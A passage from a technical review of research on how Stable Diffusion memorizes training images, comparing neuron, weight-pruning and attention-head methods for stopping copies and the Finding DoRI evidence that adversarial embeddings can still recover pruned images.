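This blurs the NeMo paper's distinction between memorization neurons and *concept neurons*, which help generate a particular subject. *Cones* (2023) looked for concept neurons in the key and value layers, so the two searches cover some of the same layers. Hintersdorf and colleagues leave to later work whether an adapted NeMo could detect concept neurons, but their phone-case neurons may already be concept neurons.

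Di and colleagues argue that the model memorizes by concept more than by prompt. They sorted the 500 candidate prompts into 12 clusters by the similarity of their text embeddings. For each prompt, they deactivated every neuron that NeMo had found for any prompt in its cluster. They scored how far each image moved away from copying, with 2 points for an exact copy that disappeared completely and negative points for new copying. The average score rose from 0.74 with ordinary NeMo to 0.83 with the pooled neurons, while one of two quality measures fell slightly, from 3.63 to 3.52. Shared triggers among similar captions would explain the gain, but pooling also deactivates more neurons per prompt, which could reduce copying even without shared concepts.

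### Triggering a copy and producing it

In the abstract of the NeMo paper, Hintersdorf and colleagues write that single neurons are often "responsible for memorizing particular training samples". In the methods section, they make the narrower claim that the neurons *trigger* the replication and that other parts of the U-Net, such as the convolutional and fully connected layers, carry it out. Deactivating the neurons interrupts the replication near its beginning.

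The narrower claim, that these neurons trigger the copying but don't store the picture, fits the evidence better. A value neuron can only pass on text information, and many different pictures can depend on the same neuron. Experiments that scaled the neurons' outputs instead of zeroing them also point to a trigger. For verbatim prompts, the median similarity to the training image was 0.79 with the outputs at three-quarters strength, 0.62 at half, 0.20 at a quarter and 0.09 at zero. Reversing the sign of the outputs had no further effect. If the neurons contained the details of the picture, halving their outputs should damage the copy much more than it did. Guidance may explain why a weakened trigger often still works, because it amplifies any preference the prompt gives to the memorized image.

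The search also tests only the original caption. Preventing that caption from reproducing the image does not show that the image is no longer stored in the weights, and *Finding DoRI* recovers most of the images in other ways. The location of the trigger is better established, since a separate search, in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, selects heads that contain 61% of NeMo's neurons.

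## Attention heads and weight subspaces linked to copying

NeMo searches for neurons one prompt at a time, so it produces a separate list for each memorized prompt. A developer would prefer one change that stops all copying, including copies nobody has found yet. Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located*, report such a change for Stable Diffusion v1.5. They delete about 1% of the weights in one type of layer, and they need only ten known memorized prompts to choose which weights to delete.

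### Scoring individual weights

Chavhan and colleagues prune weights in the U-Net's feed-forward networks. Each of the U-Net's 16 transformer blocks applies self-attention between image positions, then cross-attention to the text, then a small two-layer feed-forward network that processes each image position separately. The prompt affects this network only indirectly, through what attention has added to the image features. The pruned weights are in the network's second layer, which multiplies a vector of activations by a weight matrix $W$.

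They choose the weights with Wanda, a score that other researchers designed for shrinking language models. For the weight that connects activation $j$ to output $i$, the score is

$$S_{ij}(P)=|W_{ij}|\cdot\|H_j(P)\|_2$$

where $H_j(P)$ lists the values of activation $j$ for all prompts in a set $P$. A weight scores highly when it is large and its input is strongly active. Wanda normally deletes the weights with the lowest scores, because the network can best do without them. Chavhan and colleagues delete the ones with the highest.

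The method scores each weight by multiplying its absolute value, $|W_{ij}|$, by the norm of its input. For each output, it selects the 1% of weights with the highest scores on the memorized prompts, which is about 13 of 1,280 in the smallest layers. It keeps a selected weight only if that score exceeds the weight's score on an empty prompt. For example, if a selected weight of 0.5 has an input norm of 6 on the memorized prompts and 4 on the empty prompt, its scores are 3 and 2, so the method keeps it. Since $|W_{ij}|$ is the same in both scores, this comparison depends only on the activation. The method repeats the selection over the first few denoising steps and combines the results into a *mask*, the set of weights to zero.

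Chavhan and colleagues call these weights "memorized neurons", but each is a single number, while one of NeMo's neurons has 768 weights.

### How well one mask works for many prompts

Chavhan and colleagues drew ten random sets of ten prompts from the 500 candidates and computed a mask from each set. They tested each pruned model on the other 490 prompts. All ten models copied less than the original, and about as little as with Wen and colleagues' embedding adjustment. Pruning adds no work at generation time.

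In *Finding DoRI*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues repeated the pruning on v1.4. With masks from ten random prompts, the mean SSCD similarity for the 112 verbatim images fell from 0.90 to 0.22, and only 1% of the images still appeared in any of ten attempts. With a mask from all 500 prompts, the mean similarity was only slightly lower, at 0.20. Images generated from ordinary training captions score 0.17 against their own training images, so little copying remains. The generated images matched their prompts as well as before (CLIP score 0.34, compared with 0.33). On v2.0, similarity fell from 0.77 to 0.09 for 32 clearly memorized images.

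Deleting the weights does some damage to ordinary images. Chavhan and colleagues describe the FID on COCO captions as comparable to the original model's, but Kowalczuk and colleagues measured a rise from 14.4 to about 17. Deleting 5% of the weights raised the FID to about 26, and deleting 10% raised it to about 37.

### Does the mask belong to memorization?

Chavhan and colleagues conclude that memorization resides in a "potentially unique" compact subspace of the weights. Their subspace is a set of individual weights. Their main evidence is the overlap between masks, which is the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in either. Two random masks that each cover 1% of the weights would overlap by about 0.005. They report high overlap at every denoising step and for prompt sets of 10 to 50. The overlap is highest in the early downsampling blocks and in the upsampling blocks.

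The masks would probably overlap heavily even if they had nothing to do with memorization. The score contains $|W_{ij}|$, which does not depend on the prompts, so large weights tend to enter every mask. Comparing against an empty prompt does not remove this bias. It also cannot isolate memorization, because any prompt that describes something differs from an empty one. Masks from ordinary captions might overlap with the memorization masks just as much, but Chavhan and colleagues do not report this comparison. The 1% limit also largely guarantees that all sets yield a similar number of weights, a result they find striking.

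*ConceptPrune* (2024) describes a related method that searches the same 16 layers of v1.5 for weights that help generate an ordinary concept, such as an artist's style. It compares prompts for the concept with reference prompts rather than with an empty one. A better comparison for memorization could likewise use ordinary web captions, similar in style to Webster's, as the reference.

The test on the other 490 prompts is better evidence than the overlap because it shows that the same weights matter to many copies. But those weights may also matter to much of the model's other output. Wanda ranks weights by how much they contribute, so deleting the top 1% is a severe intervention, and an exact copy may be easier to disrupt than a plausible picture. A mask of the same size chosen from ordinary captions might therefore also reduce copying.

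Heavier pruning harms the model's images of ordinary subjects. Kowalczuk and colleagues deleted 10% of the weights and prompted the model with paraphrases of memorized captions, such as "Radiant Living with Ann Graham Lotz". The CLIP score for paraphrases of the verbatim captions fell from 0.37 to 0.33, and image quality dropped sharply. At least at that level, the deleted weights include some needed to generate the people and objects in the captions.

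Chavhan and colleagues also created new memorized images by fine-tuning v1.5 on Imagenette, a ten-class set of photographs, with 100 of the images repeated 50 times. The extraction attack of Carlini and colleagues then flagged nine of the 100, and eight were real copies. After pruning, it flagged none. However, Chavhan and colleagues searched for the weights again in the fine-tuned model, so the result does not show whether the new copies depend on the same weights as the old ones. Applying a mask from the original model would have tested this.

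### Attention heads that respond most to the prompt

*Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, by Lian, Cai and colleagues, examines whole attention heads instead of single weights. Each head has its own share of a cross-attention layer's queries, keys and values. According to *BK-SDM* (2023), a paper on compressing Stable Diffusion, every layer of v1 has eight heads, so its 16 cross-attention layers have 128 in total.

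Guidance already runs the network with and without the prompt, so every head produces two attention maps at each step, $A^c$ with the prompt and $A^u$ without it. Lian and colleagues flatten each map into one long vector and define the head's *semantic-control score* as one minus their cosine similarity:

$$S=1-\frac{\langle A^c,A^u\rangle}{\|A^c\|\,\|A^u\|}$$

The score is zero when the prompt doesn't change the attention pattern. Suppose that without a prompt, every image position puts 90% of its attention on the start embedding and spreads the rest evenly. If a prompt leaves 80% there and puts 20% on one word, the score is 0.03. If it leaves 20% there and puts 75% on a single trigger token, the score is 0.74. The score should therefore detect the shift of attention away from the start embedding that Ren and colleagues found for memorized prompts, but separately for each head.

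On v1.4, memorized prompts produce much higher scores in a few heads than in the other heads in their layer, mainly in layers 0 to 3. These are the first four layers of the downsampling half, two at the full 64 × 64 resolution and two at 32 × 32 (*P+*, 2023). The same heads stand out at almost every denoising step. Scores are more even for normal prompts.

Lian and colleagues count a head as abnormal if its score exceeds the layer's third quartile by more than 0.15 times the interquartile range. With eight heads, the rule can flag at most two, and the threshold is so low that it flags two even when the scores are evenly spaced. The count can show that memorized and normal prompts differ, but not that the flagged heads are extreme.

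When used to detect memorized prompts, the sum of the highest scores in layers 0 and 3 at the first step had an AUC of 0.984 on v1.4 and identified 78% of them at a 1% false positive rate. In the same test, Jeon and colleagues' Hessian-based score identified 83% and Wen and colleagues' metric identified 34%.

### Switching heads off

To test whether these heads contribute to copying, Lian and colleagues scaled down the outputs of three heads in each of layers 0 to 3, choosing the three with the highest scores, the three with the lowest, or three at random. Suppressing the top three reduced similarity to the training images the most, and stronger suppression reduced it further. Suppressing the bottom three had almost no effect. Suppressing random heads had an intermediate effect, which makes sense because three heads drawn at random from eight include at least one of the top three 82% of the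 time.

The bottom three heads are a weak comparison, though, because a head whose attention hardly changes with the prompt probably passes on little of it, so removing that head should not affect a copy that the prompt triggers. The ablation shows that copying depends on the heads through which the prompt acts most strongly, but not whether those heads do anything special for memorized images. A test on normal prompts bears more directly on that question. When Lian and colleagues applied their full remedy to 500 COCO captions on v1.4, the CLIP score stayed at 0.339 and the FID hardly changed. The model evidently doesn't need these heads for ordinary prompts, at least by these measures, which would not detect a change in composition.

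*Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes pruning a diffusion transformer trained on CIFAR-10 by removing the attention heads that contribute least at low noise, then fine-tuning what is left. This is meant to reduce the network's capacity to fit individual images. If this works, copying can fall after pruning even though the removed heads had no particular link to the copies.

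### What the projection removes

The full remedy does not zero the heads. For each of the top $k$ heads in a layer (three on v1.4, four on v2.0), let $H^c$ and $H^u$ be the outputs with and without the prompt, and $R=H^c-H^u$ their difference. Lian and colleagues remove the part of $H^c$ that lies along $R$:

$$\tilde H^c=H^c-\lambda\,\frac{\langle H^c,R\rangle}{\|R\|^2}\,R$$

The method selects the heads at the first step and keeps them for the whole run, so it takes only about 2% longer than Ren and colleagues' rescaling.

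They present the projection as selective, removing what causes the copy while preserving useful meaning from the prompt. At their default of $\lambda=1$, that cannot be right. Substituting $H^c=H^u+R$ gives

$$\tilde H^c=H^u-\frac{\langle H^u,R\rangle}{\|R\|^2}\,R$$

so the head's output is what it would be without a prompt, minus the part of that output along $R$. Everything the prompt added is gone. Any prompt information that survives in the image must come through other heads and layers.

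The comparison with plain zeroing fits this reading. On v1.4, both methods reduced mean similarity to 0.158, but the CLIP score was 0.259 with the projection and 0.248 with zeroing. Keeping the head's unprompted output therefore slightly improved the CLIP score without affecting copying. The number of heads suppressed also matters little. Suppressing two heads per layer gives a similarity of 0.169, and suppressing four gives 0.153, so most of the effect comes from eight of the model's 128 heads.

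These eight heads can differ between prompts because the method selects them separately for each one. "A few heads" in this paper therefore means a few per prompt, while Chavhan and colleagues use a single mask for all prompts.

### Early layers and later ones

Lian and colleagues then applied the projection to different groups of layers. The table gives the mean SSCD similarity to the training images, followed by the CLIP score, for the 500 candidate prompts on v1.4 and 219 template cases on v2.0.

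| Layers suppressed | v1.4 | v2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.512 / 0.301 | 0.631 / 0.295 |
| 0–1 | 0.374 / 0.289 | 0.598 / 0.297 |
| 0–3 | 0.158 / 0.259 | 0.266 / 0.273 |
| 4–7 | 0.426 / 0.269 | 0.398 / 0.267 |
| 8–11 | 0.441 / 0.293 | 0.617 / 0.259 |
| 12–15 | 0.396 / 0.297 | 0.626 / 0.292 |
| 4–15 | 0.218 / 0.193 | 0.370 / 0.235 |
| All | 0.069 / 0.174 | 0.146 / 0.221 |

Among groups of four layers, intervening on the first works best. On v1.4, this lowers similarity by 0.354, three times as much as intervening on any other group. Lian and colleagues conclude that memorization is mainly in the shallow layers.

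The row for layers 4–15 does not fit that conclusion well. The first four layers still work normally, with all their high-scoring heads intact, yet similarity falls to 0.218. The CLIP score is also much lower, at 0.193, which means that the images have lost most of their connection to the prompt, and an image unrelated to its prompt will not copy anything. Even so, the text signal in layers 0–3 is not enough to produce most of the copies.

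The later layers also do not act as a backup for layers 0–3, because on average the copy does not survive when layers 0–3 are suppressed. The three later groups do not seem to back one another up either. Suppressing them separately lowers similarity on v1.4 by 0.086, 0.071 and 0.116, a total of 0.273, and suppressing them together lowers it by 0.295. If they did back one another up, the joint effect should be far larger than the sum. The pattern looks more like a chain, in which breaking any important link interrupts the copy and the early links are the easiest to break.

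A layer's position in the network could explain why. Lian and colleagues point out that a change in an early layer passes through all the later ones, where it alters the image features and therefore the queries. Intervening on a layer can interrupt a process effectively even if that layer doesn't hold most of the relevant information.

According to *BK-SDM*, v2.0 has five heads in each of the first two layers and ten in each of the next two. Suppressing four heads per layer therefore removes 80% of the heads in layers 0 and 1, but this hardly affects copying. Copying drops sharply only when heads in layers 2 and 3 are suppressed as well, and layers 4–7 matter more than they do in v1.4.

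At similar levels of copying, the method keeps images closer to their prompts than earlier remedies do. For exact copies on v1.4, it has a similarity of 0.198 and a CLIP score of 0.290, compared with 0.195 and 0.265 for Ren and colleagues' rescaling.

### Agreement with the neuron search

The selected heads contain 61% of the neurons that NeMo finds, and 77% of those in layers 0–3. Each of a layer's eight heads contains an equal share of its value neurons, so any three heads contain 37.5% of them. The overlap in layers 0–3 is therefore about twice what chance would give. For the 61% figure, chance would give 37.5% if heads were selected in all of NeMo's layers, or about 30% if they were selected only in the first four.

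NeMo uses value activations and Lian and colleagues use attention maps, so this agreement supports both searches. Part of the agreement follows from the mechanism, however, because a value neuron can influence the copy only if its head attends to embeddings that depend on the prompt, and the semantic-control score tends to select those heads.

### Fine-tuned models and Stable Diffusion 3

Lian and colleagues also fine-tuned v1.4 for 500 epochs on 2,500 COCO images, then used the captions as memorized prompts. Their method again gave a better trade-off between reducing copying and matching the prompt than the other methods. They infer that the memorization-related heads also emerge in fine-tuned models. The result shows that the method also works on prompts other than Webster's, but one can't tell from a trade-off curve whether the heads are the same ones.

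The evidence from Stable Diffusion 3 is thin. Its transformer processes text and image together, so Lian and colleagues applied the method to the part where image positions attend to the text. Only 32 of the 500 candidate prompts gave a similarity above 0.30, well below the 0.7 that usually marks a reproduced training image. The method lowered mean similarity from 0.337 to 0.222 and the CLIP score from 0.263 to 0.253. Random tokens lowered similarity almost as far, to 0.225, with a CLIP score of 0.237. Lian and colleagues say the test shows that the method can be applied to such models, but reveals little about memorization in them.

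### Spiky activations

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, offer a theory of why a memorized image might depend on few units. They analyse a network small enough for exact mathematics, a denoiser with one hidden layer:

$$f(x)=W_2\,[W_1^{\top}x]_+$$

The brackets set negative values to zero, and the vector inside them is the network's *representation* of the input. Suppose the network has at least as many hidden units as training images, and the images all correlate negatively with one another. Zhang and colleagues prove that training then has a local optimum in which each image $x_i$ occupies one column of both weight matrices, scaled (without weight decay) by $1/\sqrt{\|x_i\|^2+\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. Given a noisy version of $x_i$, essentially one hidden unit responds, and the output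 is

$$f(x_i+\sigma\epsilon)\approx\frac{\|x_i\|^2}{\|x_i\|^2+\sigma^2}\,x_i$$

For an image of length 10 and a noise level of 1, this is 99% of the stored image. The representation is *spiky*, with one large entry and the rest near zero.

When there are many distinct images of each kind and fewer hidden units, the columns hold the main directions in which those images vary, and several units respond to each input. The theory also covers a mixed case, in which each heavily duplicated image gets its own column and the network generalizes over the others. This is consistent with the role of duplicates in Stable Diffusion. Zhang and colleagues trained such a network on five face photographs, and the faces appeared in its weights. Training on 10,000 faces produced general patterns instead.

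The standard deviation of the activations measures how spiky they are. The vectors (8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0) have the same length, but their standard deviations are about 2.6 and 2.0. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, measured at a low noise level, memorized images had higher standard deviations than others. Using this measure to detect memorization gave an AUC of 0.987 and a TPR of 96.1% at 1% FPR on 500 memorized and 500 other images, practically the same as Wen and colleagues' metric in that test. The standard deviation takes half as long to compute as their metric and needs no prompt, so it also works on models without text input. For a CIFAR-10 model, its TPR was 98.4% on 100 images of each kind.

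Zhang and colleagues also tried to edit images by adding the average representation of a style, scaled by an adjustable strength. As the strength increased, ordinary images took on the style gradually, while memorized ones changed little at first and then abruptly. These are selected examples, but they are consistent with the idea that a copy depends on a few dominant activations.

The theory is only weak evidence about Stable Diffusion, because a U-Net has no column as long as an image, and the theorem shows that a memorizing solution exists but does not show that training a deep network finds it. Spiky activations could also occur when the network recognizes an image that the corresponding weights do not contain. A more direct test would be to switch off the units that spike and check whether the copy disappears.

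Chavhan and colleagues computed their masks from the first few sampling steps, while Zhang and colleagues measured spikes when almost all the noise was gone. This difference in timing weakens the case for linking the two, even though Wanda favours weights with very active inputs. The spikes may reflect the network's internal state once a copy has formed, regardless of what triggered the copying. Kowalczuk and colleagues use the theory in this way, suggesting that many different text embeddings can produce the same training image because each only has to guide sampling to the same internal state.

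## Whether a memorized image is stored in one place or many

The best evidence for localized storage comes from three searches of Stable Diffusion v1, each of which found a small set of components whose removal stops most exact copying. Using their method NeMo, Hintersdorf and colleagues needed to switch off only a few neurons per prompt, often five or fewer. Chavhan and colleagues deleted about 1% of the weights in one type of layer. The heads selected in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* contain most of the neurons that NeMo finds. If these components hold the images, deleting them should remove the images from the model.

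All three searches judged success by the original captions, so they leave open whether another input could still produce the image. *Finding DoRI*, presented at ICML 2026, tests this. Antoni Kowalczuk wrote it with all five NeMo authors. Their claim became stronger over time. The paper's July 2025 title described memorization as "less local than assumed", and its October title as "not local". In the plain-language summary for ICML, they wrote that memorized images are "spread out everywhere".

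### Searching for an input that brings the image back

An *adversarial embedding* is a text embedding that makes the model reproduce a chosen image and that comes from optimization, not from encoding words. The search usually starts from the embedding of the image's caption, which consists of 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers. It adds noise to the training image, lets the pruned network predict that noise, and measures the squared error. Ordinary training would now adjust the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the embedding $y$ changes instead:

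$$y\leftarrow y-\eta\,\nabla_y\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)\big\|^2$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the update. Each update uses new noise and a new noise level, so the resulting embedding should work from any starting noise. The search needs the model's weights and the training image itself. It can therefore test whether a known image remains in a model, but it cannot discover unknown ones.

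Kowalczuk and colleagues pruned the model with either NeMo or the method of Chavhan and colleagues (called Wanda here, after its scoring rule), then ran 50 updates for each verbatim image. They counted an image as reproducible if at least one of ten generated images had an SSCD similarity to it above 0.7.

| Model and pruning | Images tested | Reproducible with original captions | Reproducible with adversarial embeddings |
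|---|---|---|---|
| v1.4, NeMo | 112 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| v1.4, Wanda | 112 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| v2.0, NeMo | 32 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| v2.0, Wanda | 32 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

After both kinds of pruning, the captions no longer produced the memorized images, but most of the images could still be recovered. The v2.0 test used only 32 image–caption pairs because no others passed the filter for clear memorization. NeMo's default settings did not stop the copying in v2.0, so Kowalczuk and colleagues adjusted them to select more neurons.

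The result for NeMo is less surprising than the result for Wanda, because switching off one value neuron leaves 5,759 others working in the layers NeMo searches, and a slightly different embedding can send a similar signal through them. A single update to the embedding was enough to recover 73% of the images. With the optimizer used, that update changes each number in the embedding by about 0.1, which moves the embedding by about a tenth of its usual length. Wanda instead deletes weights in feed-forward layers, which process the image features and could plausibly hold part of a memorized image.

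Someone who can only type prompts may not be able to exploit this. Kowalczuk and colleagues also searched for sequences of actual tokens using UnlearnDiffAtk, a method for recovering concepts that developers have tried to remove from a model, and recovered no images after either kind of pruning. But searching over tokens is harder than searching over continuous numbers, so a better search might succeed.

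### Whether the embedding itself supplies the image

The main objection is that the optimized embedding might itself contain the picture, since it has 59,136 numbers and the latent of an image has only 16,384. Kowalczuk and colleagues confirmed this problem by optimizing embeddings for 100 ordinary COCO photographs. After 1,000 updates to the embedding, the unpruned model reproduced all of them. The existence of an adversarial embedding therefore doesn't by itself prove that the model has stored the image.

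They reply that memorized images need far fewer updates. The table shows the share of images that were reproducible after each number of updates.

| Updates | Memorized, after NeMo | Memorized, after Wanda | Normal training images, no pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 25 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
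| 150 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

(These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main results give 0.72 and 0.00 for the last two columns at 50 updates.)

Normal images took about 500 updates to reach a typical similarity of 0.7, while images the model had generated from COCO captions took about 200. Those captions had already led the model to the generated images, so fast recovery requires more than that some prompt leads to the image.

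Kowalczuk and colleagues also tried to rule out false positives by limiting the length of the embedding. The embeddings of real prompts have lengths between about 220 and 280. Normal images took 2,000 updates to produce with a limit of 280 and 10,000 with a limit of 220. They call the attempt a failure because normal images still appeared eventually. But memorized images still needed only 50 updates under the tighter limit, so the gap grew from a factor of about 10 to about 200. A length limit would have made their main test more convincing.

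The 50-update cutoff exaggerates the contrast between memorized and normal images. Over those 50 updates, the typical similarity of normal images to their targets rose from 0.17 to 0.48, so the embedding contributes a good deal. Memorized images reached 0.76 after Wanda, just above the 0.7 threshold, and some of that similarity probably comes from the embedding too. The objection is much weaker for NeMo, where the typical similarity was 0.91 and recovery was almost immediate.

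### Scattered triggers

Kowalczuk and colleagues offer three further arguments against localized storage. The first is that the embeddings that trigger a memorized image are scattered across the embedding space. For one memorized image, they ran 100 searches from random starting points, and all 100 led to a copy. The resulting embeddings were further apart than their starting points. Starting from the captions of 100 normal images gave the same result. Across the whole set of verbatim images, searches from random starting points recovered 99% after NeMo and 78% after Wanda.

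This shows that no particular region of embedding space is needed, but distance in that space is a poor measure of how differently two inputs affect the network. Cross-attention does not depend on the order of the 77 embeddings. Swapping two of them also swaps their keys and values, so every image position still receives the same weighted average. Shuffling the embeddings therefore gives an input that is far from the original but produces exactly the same image, and a single trigger has a vast number of such equivalents.

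Many triggers can also lead to an image that is stored in one place. In the theory of Zhang and colleagues, for example, each memorized image occupies a single hidden unit.

### Different activations for the same image

The second argument compares activations at the first denoising step, with the starting noise held constant. One set of inputs was the 100 adversarial embeddings for a single image, and the other was 100 captions for different memorized images. According to the conference slides for *Finding DoRI*, activations should differ more between images than between triggers for the same image if storage were localized. In the layers that NeMo searches, the differences were about equally large in both sets. In Wanda's layers, they were slightly smaller for the single image.

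The value neurons in NeMo's layers multiply the text embedding by fixed weights, so triggers whose embeddings are far apart will generally give different outputs, whatever image the model then generates. Different outputs in these layers therefore add no evidence beyond the fact that the triggers are scattered.

The comparison also changes both the number of images and the kind of embedding. The captions all come from one encoder and share the same start embedding, while the adversarial embeddings began as random numbers. That difference alone could make the activations for the single image more varied. A fairer comparison would use adversarial embeddings in both sets, one for a single image and the other for many images.

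In an appendix, Kowalczuk and colleagues extend the measurement to the rest of the U-Net, where the result partly reverses. In layers that work directly on image features, such as the queries of self-attention, activations differed much more between images than between triggers for one image. The effect grew stronger deeper in the network. By the prediction in the slides, this would support localized storage. Kowalczuk and colleagues call it expected, because different pictures must eventually produce different activations. That is reasonable, but it means the test cannot settle the question. Different triggers for one image have to produce different activations near the input and similar ones near the output, wherever the network stores the image.

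### Different weights for the same image

The third argument is that NeMo and Wanda select different weights for different triggers of the same image. Kowalczuk and colleagues measured agreement between these selections with the overlap ratio that Chavhan and colleagues used for their masks, averaged over all pairs of triggers. For NeMo, agreement was about 0.6 in the first value layer and above 0.8 in the other six. For Wanda, it was below 0.6 in most layers. Agreement was similar between captions for different images.

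The high values for NeMo are partly an artefact of the formula, which counts it as perfect agreement when the search selects no neurons in a layer for either trigger. In layers two, six and seven, NeMo selects no neurons for the verbatim captions, so the high scores there are not evidence of which neurons matter. The same rule can inflate the scores in other layers. If NeMo selected a neuron in some layer for only one trigger in ten, 81% of pairs would have none for either trigger, and agreement would be at least 0.81 even if NeMo never selected the same neuron twice. The first layer gives the most meaningful figure because it contains most of the selected neurons.

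Even there, moderate agreement is weak evidence against a compact trigger, because several different sets of neurons can stop the same copy. Kowalczuk and colleagues ran a more informative test, a repeated search. They pruned the neurons that NeMo found, searched for new adversarial embeddings, applied NeMo to those, and repeated this for five rounds. New embeddings still recovered 99% of the images. In some cases NeMo found no more neurons to prune, although the copying continued. If all triggers had to pass through a few value neurons, this search should have had a good chance of finding them.

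Two Wanda masks of equal size with an agreement of 0.6 share three-quarters of their weights. Chavhan and colleagues proposed that all memorized images share one set of weights. If so, masks should overlap as much for different images as for the same image, which is what Kowalczuk and colleagues found. This overlap is consistent with the hypothesis but does not confirm it, because Wanda tends to select large weights whatever the input.

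### How much has to change to remove an image

If Wanda removes only part of the stored image, deleting more weights should make recovery harder, and it does. With 50 updates, the share of verbatim images that adversarial embeddings could recover fell from 0.73 with 1% of the weights deleted to 0.54 with 2%, 0.32 with 3%, 0.08 with 5% and 0.01 with 10%. The steady decline gives no sign that the image is stored in a small set of weights, nearly all of them in the first 1% deleted. But deleting 10% also severely damaged ordinary images (an FID of 37), and a damaged network may be worse at producing any chosen image.

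Using a separate 1% mask for each image worked better than using one mask for all, leaving only 46% of the images recoverable. This is Wanda's best result, but the typical similarity was 0.69, just below the threshold, so many of the images counted as removed must have come back nearly intact.

Kowalczuk and colleagues then tried to remove the images by retraining the whole U-Net. For each memorized image, they first used the model pruned with NeMo to generate *surrogates*, pictures with similar content that are not copies. They then searched for adversarial embeddings and trained the network to produce surrogates from them:

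$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}=\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(\tilde x_t,t,y_{\text{adv}})\big\|^2$$

where $\tilde x_t$ is a noisy surrogate. They searched for new embeddings in every epoch, starting alternately from the caption and from random numbers. Ordinary images with their captions were part of the same training, to preserve the model's other abilities. Five epochs for all 112 images took about two and a half hours on one graphics card.

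Afterwards, no memorized image could be reproduced from its caption, and adversarial embeddings recovered 2% of them. On v2.0, adversarial embeddings recovered 6%, or two of the 32 images. Training only on the ordinary images for five epochs left 98% of the memorized images recoverable on v1.4, so the adversarial embeddings and surrogates were necessary.

This result also weakens the objection that the embedding supplies the picture. Many memorized images are podcast covers or posters, which might be easier to make the network produce than photographs. If so, 50 updates should still have produced them after the retraining. The control is imperfect because the retraining specifically taught the network to respond differently to such embeddings.

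A longer search recovers more of the images. With 100 updates from random starts, the search recovered 29% of them, compared with 8% of normal images after 100 updates from their captions. When the training itself used embeddings from 100 updates, the search recovered 5%. The default training therefore seems to leave traces of some images that stronger training can remove.

v1.4 largely kept its image quality. Its FID improved from 14.4 to 13.6, but it did worse on two automatic measures of human preference. On one of these measures, its average rank among five versions was 3.19, compared with 2.61 for the original model. Another epoch of training on 80,000 ordinary images improved its rank to 2.74, and after that only 3% of the memorized images could be recovered.

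Kowalczuk and colleagues take the success of full retraining as further evidence that memorization is distributed. They also tried LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by restricting the change in each weight matrix to at most 128 independent directions. They applied it to all the fully connected layers, and in another run to the convolutional layers as well. Adversarial embeddings still recovered memorized images after 50 epochs, though they give no numbers for this result.

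However, LoRA changes layers throughout the network and limits only how complicated each change can be. Its failure suggests that removal requires complicated changes or that this training setup was unsuitable, but it is weak evidence about where the images are stored. Full retraining changes every weight, so it can succeed whether an image depends on a thousand weights or on all of them. Changing the whole network is not enough by itself. SISS, an earlier method for removing individual training images, also updates the whole U-Net, yet 39% of the images remained recoverable. Training against many triggers seems to matter more than the number of weights that change.

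### Trigger, content and erasure

Much of the disagreement comes from using "local" for three different properties: whether the network detects the trigger in one place, whether it stores the image's content in one place, and whether a small edit can erase that content. A memorized image can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a single neuron can pass on the trigger for an image whose content depends on millions of weights. An image stored in a single layer can also be hard to erase if nobody knows which weights to change.

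For a given caption, the network appears to respond to the trigger in a few places, as the neuron search showed. This is consistent with the results for adversarial embeddings, which are different triggers and can act through different parts of the network. Those results also show that some features of the captions aren't needed to trigger a memorized image. Kim and No note that all previously reported memorized prompts have fewer than 40 tokens, which leaves more than 30 near-copies of the end embedding in the padding. A search that starts from random numbers has no such copies at the start and still finds a trigger.

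Despite its title, *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* is also about how a prompt triggers a memorized image, not where the network stores it. Lian and colleagues suggest that the early cross-attention layers are a bottleneck where the text first sets the subject and layout, and that later layers mainly refine the result. They tested memorized captions but not adversarial embeddings. Their method might resist such embeddings better than NeMo does, because it selects heads anew for every input and would suppress the ones that a new embedding uses most. If the embeddings still produced copies with those heads suppressed, the bottleneck would apply only to captions.

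Nobody has found where the network stores the content of a memorized image. The recovered images show that enough of that content remains to reproduce them after the weights selected using NeMo or Wanda are removed. The content could be spread across the U-Net, or it could be stored compactly in a place that both methods miss. Kowalczuk and colleagues acknowledge that they analyzed weights in only selected layers and that self-attention or convolutional layers might show signs of localized storage. Hintersdorf and colleagues' earlier test on convolutional layers does not rule out storage there in a small group of units with some redundancy.

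On v1.4 and v2.0, neither of the two small permanent edits tested so far reliably removes exact copies of training images. This matters most for models with public weights, where anyone can search for the copies that remain. The tests covered only two ways of choosing which weights to edit, and a better one might work.

Researchers could look for the content by starting with the retrained version of v1.4, from which the images are almost gone, and restoring the original weights one group at a time, such as all the self-attention layers at one resolution. After each change, they would search for new adversarial embeddings. If one small group brought back most of the images and random groups of the same size did not, that would favour localized storage. A gradual return that depended mainly on the number of weights restored would favour distributed storage. This test could mislead if retraining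 blocked the routes to an image without removing the image itself. Restoring a small group might then reopen a route and make it seem that the image was stored in that group.

A more decisive experiment would train two models identically, except that one sees many copies of a particular image and the other never sees it. Researchers could then transplant groups of weights from the first model into the second. Because the second model has no stored copy of the image, a transplant could not work just by restoring access to one. If a small transplant made the image recoverable within 50 updates, while transplants of the same size from elsewhere did not, the transplanted weights would have to hold the content. If only large transplants from many layers worked, the content would be distributed.

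## When only part of an image is copied

When Hintersdorf and colleagues switched off neurons for template prompts, the median similarity to the training image could hardly fall because it was already only 0.04. Many of the generated images may well have contained part of a training image, but the similarity score, SSCD, compares whole images. The usual example of partial copying is a shop photograph of a room in which only the carpet varies. Kim and Lee note that about 85% of the memorized prompts known for Stable Diffusion v2 begin with "Shaw Floors", a carpet brand.

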